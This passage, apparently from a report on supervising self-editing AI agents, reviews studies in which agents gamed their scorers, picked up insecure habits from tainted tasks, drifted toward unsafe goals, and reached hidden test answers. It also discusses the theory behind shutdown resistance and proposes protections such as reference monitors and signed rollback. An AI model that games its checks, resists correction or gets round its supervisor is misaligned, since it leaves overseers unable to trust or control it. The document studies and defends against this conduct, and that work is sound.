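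Version 114 had a perfect score, the best in the archive. The archive stores each version's parent and the exact change between them, so Zhang and colleagues could trace that score to a single edit and read what the edit had done. They do not report what first made them look. A lineage record like this helps people investigate a suspicious score but does not flag one, so a firm needs a rule for when to check the record. Good reasons to check include an unusually large gain and a very high score after only a few edits.

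The agent could not see the detector's code, and the researchers found that this kind of gaming happened more often when it could. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. If the protected core had written the log, no edit could have removed the markers.

### Four gamed scorers in 104 runs

The Infinity Machine keeps its scorers in a protected kernel that agents can't edit, but agents still exploited them. Ganesan recorded 104 runs on 14 research problems, in which agents submitted solutions for the kernel to score. All the runs used the original scaffolding, and the exploits were in the submitted solutions. They are still relevant to self-editing agents, because a gate also depends on a scorer, which could have the same kinds of loophole.

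| Problem | What the scorer was meant to reward | What the agent submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers | Fewer parameters, the numbers that define the network | A "one-parameter" network with four more parameters written into its code as constants |
| Find a larger error-correcting code for seven quantum bits | A larger code that works | A code that did not work but earned more partial credit than a smaller one that did |
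| Find planets that dim their stars, first scorer | Dips in brightness caused by planets or other real objects | Measurement glitches and about 90 easy pairs of stars that eclipse each other |
| The same search, second scorer | The same | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips, two categories with no limit on credit |

Some of the glitches should have been easy to reject, because they showed dips of 500% to 1,200% and nothing can block more than 100% of a star's light. But the scorer had no rule about physical limits until Ganesan added one.

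In two of the four cases, the agents openly disclosed the exploit. The agents working on the adding network listed the constants as a "review risk" in their final message. In the second planet search, an agent wrote in its notebook that the extra credit was in the unlimited categories, then submitted hundreds of claims in them. Ganesan rightly concludes that reading agents' notes is an easy way to detect gaming, and a firm could have another model read them every night. But the notes revealed only half of the known cases, and an agent that does not recognise an exploit as a problem has no reason to mention it.

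Agents also reported faults they could have ignored. Two agents working on a quantum-computing problem pointed out that the checking program they were given crashed because its settings were incomplete. Such reports make it harder to attribute the gaming to a general wish to deceive. The agents seem to have worked towards the stated score, and whether the result was useful depended on how well that score matched the goal.

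Four incidents in 104 runs may sound like a small problem, but most runs produced no improvement that could have been false.

| Result compared with the solution the agent started from | Runs |
|---|---|
| Higher score | 39 |
| Same score | 58 |
| Lower score | 2 |
| No valid solution | 5 |

Of the 39 runs with higher scores, eight owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that Ganesan later corrected, so about a fifth of the apparent improvements were at least partly false. This figure is more useful for a gate, because a gate mainly accepts versions that appear to be better. It comes from one operator and one model, and any unnoticed loophole would raise it.

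### A score that pointed the wrong way

The Infinity Machine can also choose its own research problem and write the program that scores the answers. Ganesan tried this in three runs separate from the 104. Because no person reviews the scoring program in this mode, it has to pass several checks. The kernel runs it on examples with known results, another agent tries to make it accept invalid answers, and a third agent later checks the final answer without seeing the scoring program.

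In one run, the agent chose to look for a smaller sorting network. This is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order, and the best known network for 31 items uses 180. The agent meant to give a network of 186 comparisons a score of 0 and one of 175 a score of 1, but it entered the two limits in the wrong order. For a network of $x$ comparisons, the system therefore calculated

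$$\text{score} = \frac{x - 175}{186 - 175}$$

The 180-comparison record received 0.455, a worse network of 186 received 1, and a record-breaking network of 179 would have received 0.364.

None of the checks caught the mistake. The kernel verified that the program counted comparisons correctly and rejected invalid networks, but it did not verify that the program gave better networks higher scores. The agent that tried to exploit the program read the limits as their author had intended, so it reported that the record scored 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this did not match the recorded 0.455, but did not work out why.

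The mistake did no harm, because no agent found a valid network with fewer than 180 comparisons or submitted a larger one. If an agent had found one with 179, the system would have treated it as worse and reported the old record. Ganesan had made the same error by hand on a chip-design problem but noticed it before any agent started work.

The checks did help in another of the three runs, where the exploiting agent discovered that the supposed record was out of date, which prevented a false claim of success. But they tested only whether the program accepted the right answers, not whether it ranked them correctly. Ganesan proposes adding examples of different quality and confirming that the better ones score higher. The ticket-repair firm can do this by damaging a copy of a good version of its agent, for instance by removing its search tool, and confirming that the gate scores the original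 higher. If the gate fails this test, the firm should not use it to judge any edits.

### What hidden test data caught and missed

Hidden data worked best when it tested a prediction that followed from an agent's answer. In the planet search, agents saw only the earlier observations of each star, and only the scorer could see the later ones. If a planet orbits a star every five days, the dips in the star's brightness should continue on schedule in the later observations. About a quarter of the easy star pairs in the first planet search failed this test. The one planet candidate that survived all the checks passed it, and the probability of such a match by chance alone was about 0.002.

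But in the second search the agent moved to claiming single dips, and the test could not catch these 240 claims. A single dip has no schedule, so it gives no prediction that the hidden later observations could contradict.

A loophole in the scoring rule also affects hidden data, because the same rule usually scores both sets. The list of objects from the first planet search scored 94.5 on the visible data and 77.5 on the hidden data, which would reassure anyone who compared the two. When Ganesan applied the corrected rule, the scores fell to 30.5 and 21.75. The adding network and the quantum code had no separate hidden data. The kernel ran the same checking program again, so it repeated the same mistake.

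Hidden tests can also leak. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes improvements reads the hidden tests for the task the parent failed, so it could in principle pass the answers on. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. Copied answers also could not explain the gain on a different benchmark, Polyglot, where the version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, twice the starting agent's score.

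These cases suggest that hidden data is good at exposing edits that help only on familiar tasks, but that the scoring rule needs a separate test. Ganesan tested the final rule for the planet search on objects whose nature was already known. It accepted 47 of 60 known candidates from one catalogue and 30 of 49 known planets from another, and rejected all 80 random fakes. By the same calculation as for the supervisor's deliberate faults, 80 correct rejections are consistent with a false acceptance rate of up to 3.7%. The true rate could be higher for an agent's claims, because an agent looks for whatever the rule accepts, whereas these fakes were generated at random.

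The ticket-repair firm can build a similar test from its records of tickets that customers reopened because the first repair was wrong. The scorer should reject those first repairs and accept the ones that eventually worked. The set should include wrong repairs that passed the tests at the time, because a self-edit could multiply such mistakes without lowering its score. Whenever an engineer finds a new way to get a high score for bad work, the firm should add that example to the set and rescore the versions it has already accepted. Otherwise, a version that benefited from the loophole could remain the last known good version.

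## Slow changes in goals and habits that tests do not report

Silent drift is a change in the agent's goals or habits that none of the system's measurements detect. Unlike a gamed score, it gives engineers no number to question.

Suppose version 15 of the ticket-repair agent adds a line to its own instructions telling it to include every detail the customer might need in its emails. Customers like the fuller emails and write back less often. But some tickets concern shared bookings, and in a few of those emails the agent now includes another traveller's phone number. The repair is still correct, the tests pass and the ticket closes. The gate scores only repairs, so version 15 gets the same score with this habit as without it.

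### What a comparison of scores leaves out

Let $m(v)$ stand for everything the gate measures about version $v$, such as its pass rate, its cost and its results on protected cases. Let $h(v)$ stand for all its other habits. The gate applies some rule $R$ to the measurements of the old version $v$ and the new version $v'$:

$$\text{accept } v' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R\big(m(v),\, m(v')\big) = 1$$

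The rule does not use $h$, so two candidates with the same measurements get the same verdict, however much their other habits differ. The rule therefore does not limit how far $h$ can change over a sequence of edits that all pass. Testing on more tickets makes $m$ more precise but still does not measure $h$. Comparing each version with a fixed early one stops small losses from adding up, but it also misses changes in $h$ if it uses the same scores.

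A gate can also measure the right thing too seldom. Suppose an engineer adds a check for other people's details in emails, and the habit shows in one ticket in 1,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 500 checks is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

It would take about 3,000 checks, or 75 working days of tickets, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad email. Even then, the gate may not catch it. One bad email in 500 lowers the average score by only 0.2 points, well within the gate's 3-point allowance, so the gate has to count any such email as a failure, whatever the average score.

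Rollback does not help, because nothing triggers it. Version 15 becomes the last known good version. Versions 16 and 17 inherit its instruction, and each becomes the last known good version in turn. If version 18 crashes a month later, the supervisor restores version 17, which still has the habit.

When a customer complains, the engineers will struggle to find the edit responsible. The search for the time-zone fault was quick because a single run showed whether a version had it. This habit is so rare that they need about 3,000 clean runs to clear one version, unless they can write tickets that trigger it. Sometimes no single edit is responsible, as with the decline under accumulated rules, each of which had passed the gate on its own.

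### An insecure habit learned from tainted tasks

The most direct evidence comes from deliberate tampering. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) acted as an outsider who supplies an agent's test tasks but cannot modify the agent or its model. They gave three self-editing coding agents, SICA, Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, tainted tasks that encouraged the insecure habit of writing code that skips the check that a website is genuine. After several rounds of self-improvement, each agent solved ten neutral tasks three times. None of these tasks called for skipping the check.

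SICA skipped the check in 30 of 30 solutions in each of three runs, two with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hyperagents, with Sonnet 4.5, also skipped it in 30 of 30 solutions in both of its runs. Four or five rounds of editing were enough to produce this habit. Agents that had improved themselves on clean versions of the same tasks never skipped the check. The habit also carried over to larger programs in which contacting a website was a minor detail. In those programs, the affected agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions, while the original agents never did.

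The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to affect. Its standing instructions ask for general improvements and discourage changes aimed at particular tasks, and in preliminary runs it never built the kind of tool that would carry the habit. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions before the tampering worked. The altered agent then produced 30 insecure solutions out of 30 with Qwen3.5-397B, but none with Sonnet 4.5 or a third model. The original instructions had no security purpose, so their protection was probably accidental, but other designers can copy it. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the habit in this scaffolding but adopted it in two others, so a model's resistance in one scaffolding may not carry over to another.

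The insecure code fetched the right page on every ordinary site, so a gate that checks only whether code works would have promoted these versions. A second habit, skipping digital signature checks, spread less evenly. It appeared in 43 of 48 neutral solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA.

SICA's built-in committee of three model reviewers approved the first habit. With Qwen3.5-397B, the reviewers objected to complexity and a lack of testing but not to the security risk. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the habit a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the habit stayed.

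Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer with instructions to veto any security problem. It approved the first proposal on the grounds that the agent would skip the check only in tests, but half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. In the next round it refused, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single run, but the first approval suggests that the reviewer had weighed the risk against the score. A firm could avoid this by hiding scores from its security reviewer and making the veto binding.

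The habit persisted after Roesner and Kohno took the tainted tasks away. They let one affected agent of each kind continue to improve itself on other tasks, then counted insecure solutions again.

| Tasks for further improvement | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions of the tainted tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
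| Cleaning tasks aimed at this habit | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks gave the agents no reason to drop the habit, since secure and insecure code both passed. The general security tasks included one about this check, but the habit showed there only about half the time, so the pressure to change was weak. Only the targeted tasks worked, and only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a narrower form of it, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. Targeted tasks can only be written by someone who knows what the habit is, and nobody knows this when the drift is silent.

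The researchers also found that Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine both left the solutions to coding tasks within the agent's reach, and that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used them in preliminary runs. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the fault in Hyperagents and the proposed repair. The older models in their own coding experiments may never have exploited it, but the leak is still a reason for engineers to test whether agents can reach data meant to be hidden, and to repeat the test when they change models.

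These experiments used few runs, and every tainted task encouraged the same habit. It is unknown whether a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect. But an agent can learn a bad habit from a test environment that no one has tampered with. The ticket-repair firm's stand-in mail server accepts every address, so an agent that stops checking addresses does no worse in the tests.

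### Drift from ordinary work

Other studies have looked for harmful changes in agents that learn from ordinary tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such changes "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% with the summaries in its context, although its model had not changed.

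In another experiment, a system spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to raise its score on programming exercises. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the change looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request tends to be the most harmful one.

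Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It was still behaving safely at round 50 but was behaving badly by round 60. Between those tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked more closely at the cause by testing seven models with fixed weights, whose memories held only experience from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

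To test whether longer prompts caused this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% with memories gathered during use, so the content of the memories mattered. They were mostly about how to complete a task and rarely about when to stop, and retrieving more of them made the agent less safe. Safety did not recover by itself, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

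A ticket-repair agent seldom receives a request for harmful code, so these rates do not apply to it directly. The personal assistants in *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) are closer to its situation. Each assistant could edit its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback on everyday tasks. Das and colleagues gave later tasks to both the edited agent and an unedited copy. The edited agents completed 47.2% of them and the unedited ones 35.7%. But the edited agents also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 cases, for example by revealing private information, while the unedited agents never did.

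That contrast is exaggerated because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the edited agent failed and the unedited one stayed safe. Across all the tasks they tried, the edited agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unedited ones in 833 (24%). Both rates are probably higher than in normal use, since the researchers were looking for failures. The difference between the rates is more informative, and a gate based on completed tasks would have missed it. In one case, an agent rewrote a tool so that hiding personal data became optional instead of the default.

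Together, these studies leave little doubt that self-improvement can make an agent less safe while its scores rise. None of them measures how often this happens in everyday use, where nobody chooses tasks to expose the problem.

### Habits that pass through the records

An agent may also drift from its goal within one long run, without editing anything. Arike and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with a stated goal, such as maximizing profit, while messages urged them towards a competing one. Over runs of more than 100,000 tokens, every agent drifted to some degree. One apparent cause was that agents increasingly copied patterns from their earlier behavior as the record of it grew.

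Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at step $t$ by where the money was:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in shares that fit the stated goal, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount in shares that conflict with it. An agent that follows its goal completely scores 0, and one that has abandoned it scores 1. The newer models stayed close to 0 for all 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 held to the goal consistently across the share-trading tests. In a second setting, a hospital emergency room, inherited drift depended heavily on the circumstances, and newer models may resist inherited drift better there.

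This matters for self-editing agents because each version reads the records of the versions before it. If an engineer deletes version 15's instruction about emails, version 18 may still copy the habit from a month of old emails. Another of Menon and colleagues' tests suggests that old records can strongly influence an agent. They changed the goal in an agent's instructions after 15 steps but left the record of its earlier work in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. Engineers who restore an old version should therefore start it in a new conversation, without records that show the habit.

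### Would an agent protect its own goals?

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, which suggests that a capable agent would prevent such drift by itself. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. An agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future versions want the same thing, so it has a reason to preserve its goals.

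Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In simplified form, let $u$ be the agent's current utility function, and let $V_u(\pi)$ be the total utility it expects, by the standard of $u$, from behaving according to a plan $\pi$:

$$V_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} u_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

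In this formula, $u_t$ is the utility at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Let $\pi_u$ be the best plan by the standard of $u$, and $\pi_w$ the plan the agent would follow if it replaced $u$ with another function $w$. Since $\pi_u$ is the best plan for $u$,

$$V_u(\pi_u) \ge V_u(\pi_w)$$

The agent therefore never gains from changing its goal, judged by its current standard. It may still make edits that leave its behavior essentially the same, such as speeding up its code.

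The argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how an edit will change its later behavior. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first condition with an agent that is rewarded for playing chess well and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest value. If the agent judges the future by whatever function it will have then, the replacement looks perfect, and it stops caring about chess. An agent that can't foresee the effects of an edit may damage its goals by accident, because it expects to go on acting as before.

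Neither condition holds reliably for the ticket-repair agent. It is guided partly by the model's weights, which its edits do not change, and partly by a page of instructions that it rewrites. The instructions are to repair tickets well and keep customers informed, but they don't specify how much privacy to give up for a more helpful email. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which Omohundro presented the argument, has a similar example of a system that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify such goals, but when an agent's goals are partly text, clarifying a goal can change it. Version 15's line about emails reads like a faithful interpretation of "keep customers informed".

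Lin and colleagues also found that their agent failed to predict most of the tasks its edits would break. In most of these systems, a gate or an archive helps decide which edits survive by keeping the versions with good scores, so a habit that raises the score can spread even if the agent objects to it. This seems to have happened in the SICA run where the agent kept an insecure habit it had objected to.

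The fixed weights provide some stability, and more capable agents may come closer to meeting both conditions. This may not help, because an agent that had already drifted would have the same reason to protect its new goals from the engineers. Menon and colleagues raise the related concern that agents resistant to drift may also be harder to correct.

If the agent does not preserve its goals, something outside it has to. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that safety must decline in a closed group of self-evolving agents with no outside correction. A standard result in information theory makes the idea plausible. If each version $v_{n+1}$ depends on the original safety rules $X$ only through the version before it, then the information $I$ it carries about those rules cannot increase:

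$$I(X; v_{n+1}) \le I(X; v_n)$$

Later versions cannot recover what an earlier one loses, but a version need not lose anything, since a file can be copied exactly. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated self-modification without any human input. The ticket-repair firm does not need the answer, because its system is not closed. The protected core can keep the original rules, and engineers can check the agent against them.

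### Partial remedies inside the loop

Researchers have measured several remedies that change what the agent learns or how it uses what it has learned. The table shows three of them, and the last row gives the best result among six models.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Before self-improvement | After, without the remedy | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Refusals of harmful code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
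| Checking saved skills when the agent writes and reuses them | Harm during later harmless tasks | 0% in a trial run | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| A supervising model that comments on the agent's training | Resistance to shortcuts that earn undeserved rewards | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

The first result is from Shao and colleagues, and the second is from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. Nine of the 21 tasks in each test sequence were malicious, so the drift did not come from ordinary work alone. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into later harmless tasks. Self-improvement also made the agents more useful in 15 combinations, so ranking the methods by usefulness would have hidden the problem. The remedy checks each skill twice because a procedure acceptable for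 one task can do harm in another.

The third result is the best available evidence that limited supervision can reduce the loss of safety. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supervising language model reviewed parts of each training step and pointed out problems without giving solutions. The average of two ability measures and three safety measures came close to its maximum when the supervisor reviewed only 30% to 40% of the material.

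Roesner and Kohno cite an earlier version of this study in favour of human supervision, but they note that the human was simulated. The agents also retrained their weights instead of editing scaffolding, and the supervisor did not always restore safety. For one small model, attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time before training, 24.1% after ordinary training and 22.5% after training with the supervisor. The study is a reason to try having people read a third of an agent's edits, but nobody has shown that this would work equally well.

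Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 55% of the harm from edited tools. If the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look normal.

### Fixed tests, version 1 and rebuilding

**Fixed behavioral tests** let the gate measure some of the hidden habits. The ticket-repair firm could write tickets that tempt the agent to reveal private details, skip a test or promise a refund, and count any violation as a failure even if the repair is good. Like other hidden tests, these tickets and their results belong in the protected core, where the agent cannot see them.

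Such tests can also make a rare habit common. Suppose shared bookings account for one ticket in 200, and the agent reveals another traveller's details in one in five of them. That is one ticket in 1,000 overall. If the engineers test only shared bookings, the chance of missing the habit in 14 tickets is

$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$$

Fourteen well-chosen tickets are therefore as useful as about 3,000 ordinary ones, but somebody has to think of shared bookings first. The wording also matters, since the one relevant task in Roesner and Kohno's general security set revealed the habit only half the time. The firm should test each habit with several differently worded tickets, including real ones.

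**Comparison with version 1** can reveal habits that nobody thought to test. The engineers give both versions the same current tickets and compare their scores and their behavior, such as how long their emails are, which files they open, how many tests they run, and how often they ask for help. Longer emails would have stood out within days of version 15's edit, and an engineer who read a few might have asked what the extra text contained.

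This comparison needs many tickets if the change is small. The firm would need about 500 tickets per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 24% and 32%, which Das and colleagues found. Most of the differences it finds will also be improvements, because self-editing is meant to change how the agent works. A person has to decide which ones are acceptable. Comparing the versions every week makes this easier because it narrows the cause of a sudden change to a few edits, much as Shao and colleagues' regular tests placed the refund habit between rounds 50 and 60.

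**Periodic rebuilding** can remove drift that nobody has detected. For example, once a month the engineers go back to a trusted version and reapply only the edits that they can explain and still want. Everything else is dropped, including merged notes, forgotten rules and habits that nobody chose. At two new versions a week, the engineers have eight or nine edits to read each month.

An engineer or the trusted version should do the rebuilding, not the current agent, because a self-editing agent with a bad habit could write that habit into its replacement. Ken Thompson described a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software, in a 1984 lecture that the title of Roesner and Kohno's paper refers to. His compiler had a hidden flaw, which it reinserted whenever somebody used it to build a new compiler from clean source code.

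Rebuilding also fails if the agent then relearns the same habit. In Roesner and Kohno's two SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B, fresh copies of the agent picked up the insecure habit within one or two rounds. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the decline in safety came early. The firm therefore has to correct the tasks or records from which the agent learned the habit before the agent resumes editing. To identify them, the engineers can run the rebuilt version and the one it replaces on the same tickets, then investigate any differences not explained by the edits they deliberately left out.

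## Keeping the supervisor out of the agent's reach

Gates, trials, rollback and tests for drift all depend on a protected core that the agent cannot change. The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's plan for making this safe. The panel assumed that any user might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

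1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It checks every attempt, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the monitor is too large to check, nobody can confirm that it meets the other two requirements.

The monitor consults a table of who may do what to each part of the system. For the ticket-repair firm, the table might look like this:

| | Next version's files | Stored versions | Gate and hidden tests | History | Supervisor's code |
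|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read and write | Read | No access | Read | No access |
| Gate | Read | Add | Read and run | Add entries | No access |
| Supervisor | No access | Read and start | Start | Add entries | Run |
| Two engineers together | Read and write | Read and remove | Read and write | Read | Read and write |

A careless agent is a milder threat than a hostile user, but the firm should still plan for hostility, because outsiders write the tickets that the agent reads, and Roesner and Kohno's tainted tasks gave agents a lasting bad habit. The panel also thought that a system designed only to withstand accidents was unlikely to be made secure later. Every team the panel knew of that had tried to break into the computers of the time had succeeded. A failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

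### Preventing changes to the core

The firm can run the supervisor on the agent's machine under a separate account and deny the agent's account write access to the supervisor's files. This costs almost nothing, but both programs still rely on the same operating system, and a flaw in it could let the agent interfere with the supervisor. They share less if the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system. If the supervisor has its own computer, they share little more than the network and the accounts that administer both machines. Separate computers add little protection, though, if the agent has the password to the cloud account that controls them both.

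The Infinity Machine's local sandboxes have a read-only system disk, no network connection and no copy of the core's files. Ganesan started one research session from an ordinary terminal instead of the background program that normally keeps sessions running, and the session lost a run when the terminal's process died. A supervisor can fail the same way if it was started by a program that the agent can stop.

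Some protected files have to change eventually, so the supervisor needs a way to recognise an approved change, such as a digital signature. When a version passes, the gate signs it with a secret key, and the supervisor uses a matching public key to check the signature before it starts the version. If anyone has altered the version since, the check fails. The signature should cover everything stored with the version, including its notes and model settings. A valid signature proves only that the gate approved the version, so a faulty gate will sign faulty versions.

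Verified start-up applies the same check to the supervisor. The first program a computer runs comes from memory that ordinary software cannot rewrite. That program checks the signature on the next one before running it, and so on through the operating system to the supervisor. If one of these programs has been altered, the computer stops before running it. These checks happen only at start-up, so the firm should restart the supervisor's machine regularly.

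The history also needs a separate home, because engineers will rely on it when another protection fails. The core can send each entry immediately to a computer that accepts additions but no changes. To expose tampering, it can give each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that depends on the previous fingerprint as well:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But someone who could rewrite the log could also recompute the whole chain, or cut off its end. The core should therefore save the latest fingerprint in another place every few minutes.

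### Leaving no way around the core

Anderson's panel illustrated the second requirement with a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. While the operating system worked on a program's behalf, it was in effect an extension of that program. The panel concluded that any program exempt from the monitor's checks is part of the monitor, and must be as hard to tamper with and as easy to analyse as the rest of it.

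A gate has the same difficulty because it runs code that the agent wrote. If it runs a new version under its own account, that version has the gate's permissions during the test. The gate should instead run each version in a sandbox with only the agent's permissions and judge the results from outside the sandbox.

The firm must also look for routes that avoid the core. The proof of Exo's protections assumes that no such route exists, and Irregular's agents could replace their own model because the researchers had given them the means to deploy a new one. If one of the ticket-repair agent's tools can reach the mail server directly, for example, the agent can send email without the core checking it.

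A reference monitor does not establish who is giving an order; the panel left that to other security measures. The supervisor should therefore accept a command to stop or roll back only if the command comes with a key that the engineers hold. A ticket marked as coming from the engineering team should have no effect on it.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet. The panel considered the Honeywell operating system, with its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large to check. The firm's supervisor might need only a few hundred lines, but it would probably run on Linux, which has tens of millions, so the firm's core would fail the panel's standard. The firm can reduce the risk by running the supervisor on a machine with very little other software and installing security fixes promptly.

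### Guarding the power to roll back

Rolling back can restore a security hole that a later version fixed. Suppose versions 1 to 19 of the ticket-repair agent use a file-reading library with a security hole, and version 20 uses a fixed one. If version 20 crashes three times, the supervisor restores version 19 and the hole comes back. An outsider who knew of the hole might try to cause those crashes. Version 19's signature is still valid, so checking signatures does not prevent the rollback.

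Phone makers deal with the problem by storing a minimum version number in protected memory. The phone refuses to start any system below that number, even one with a genuine signature. The firm could give every version $v$ a security level $s(v)$, which rises only when a version repairs a security hole, and let the supervisor start a version only if

$$\text{the signature on } v \text{ is valid and } s(v) \ge m$$

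The minimum $m$ can rise but not fall. Ordinary edits do not change the security level, so the supervisor can still undo them freely.

Raising $m$ too early would leave the supervisor with nothing to restore. When the engineers repair the library in version 20, they should also put the repaired library into a copy of version 19, test that copy and sign it as a new fallback before they raise $m$. If a hole is too dangerous to leave open until the fallback is ready, the supervisor can stop the agent and let tickets wait. The delay would do this firm little harm, but a hospital or a power station might not be able to accept it.

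The protection should not make emergencies harder to handle. One engineer should be able to stop the agent or return to an approved version at any hour, since a mistaken stop causes only a delay. Approving a new fallback or changing the supervisor should require two engineers. The agent may report a fault, but it should not choose which version replaces the current one.

### Who may update the supervisor

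The supervisor will need repairs too, as Loom's timing faults showed, and a coding agent is an obvious choice to write them. Ganesan used an AI coding assistant to help repair bugs in the Infinity Machine's core, and this is now ordinary practice. It need not be unsafe, but a tool could insert a hidden flaw, so Anderson's panel wanted the people who build security software to work in a secure environment and check their tools' output. The ticket-repair agent should not write its own supervisor, for the same reason that it should not rebuild itself. A separate assistant can draft the repair for two engineers to read and sign.

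The new supervisor then needs a fallback. The firm can keep the old one installed and let the operating system start it if the new one fails to report within a minute. The chain of fallbacks has to end somewhere, preferably in a very simple program that rarely changes.

Keeping the core out of the agent's reach may reduce performance only slightly. In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues let their hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing which stored version to edit next, which they had kept fixed in the main experiments. The agents started by choosing at random and soon invented more sophisticated methods.

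| Rule for choosing the next parent | Average test score on paper decisions and robot rewards |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 |
| Editable by the agent | 0.491 |
| Fixed, written by engineers | 0.532 |

With five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant. The agents improved on a poor rule, but there is no evidence that they could have improved on a good one.

### Corrigibility: an agent that accepts being stopped

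A protected core limits how far the agent can interfere with its supervisor. Separate theoretical work examines whether the agent has a reason to interfere at all. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an agent as corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. By default, an agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to resist, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run.

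They study a simple case in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a function $U_N$ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function $U$ that gives the agent

1. a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button;
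2. no reason to prevent the press;
3. no reason to cause the press;
4. a reason to make sure that any successor or helper it builds also obeys shutdown commands;
5. otherwise, the same goals as $U_N$.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth $c$, and there is a 20% chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent's expected utility is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2c$. If $c = 0$, this is 8, and an agent that could prevent the press by giving up 1 unit of utility would do so and get 9. If $c = 20$, the expected utility is 12, but the agent could get 20 by making sure that somebody presses the button. The agent gains by interfering unless $c = 10$.

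The value of normal work keeps changing, so no fixed $c$ stays right for long. Utility indifference, a method that Soares and colleagues adapt from Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. If $a$ is the agent's first action, then

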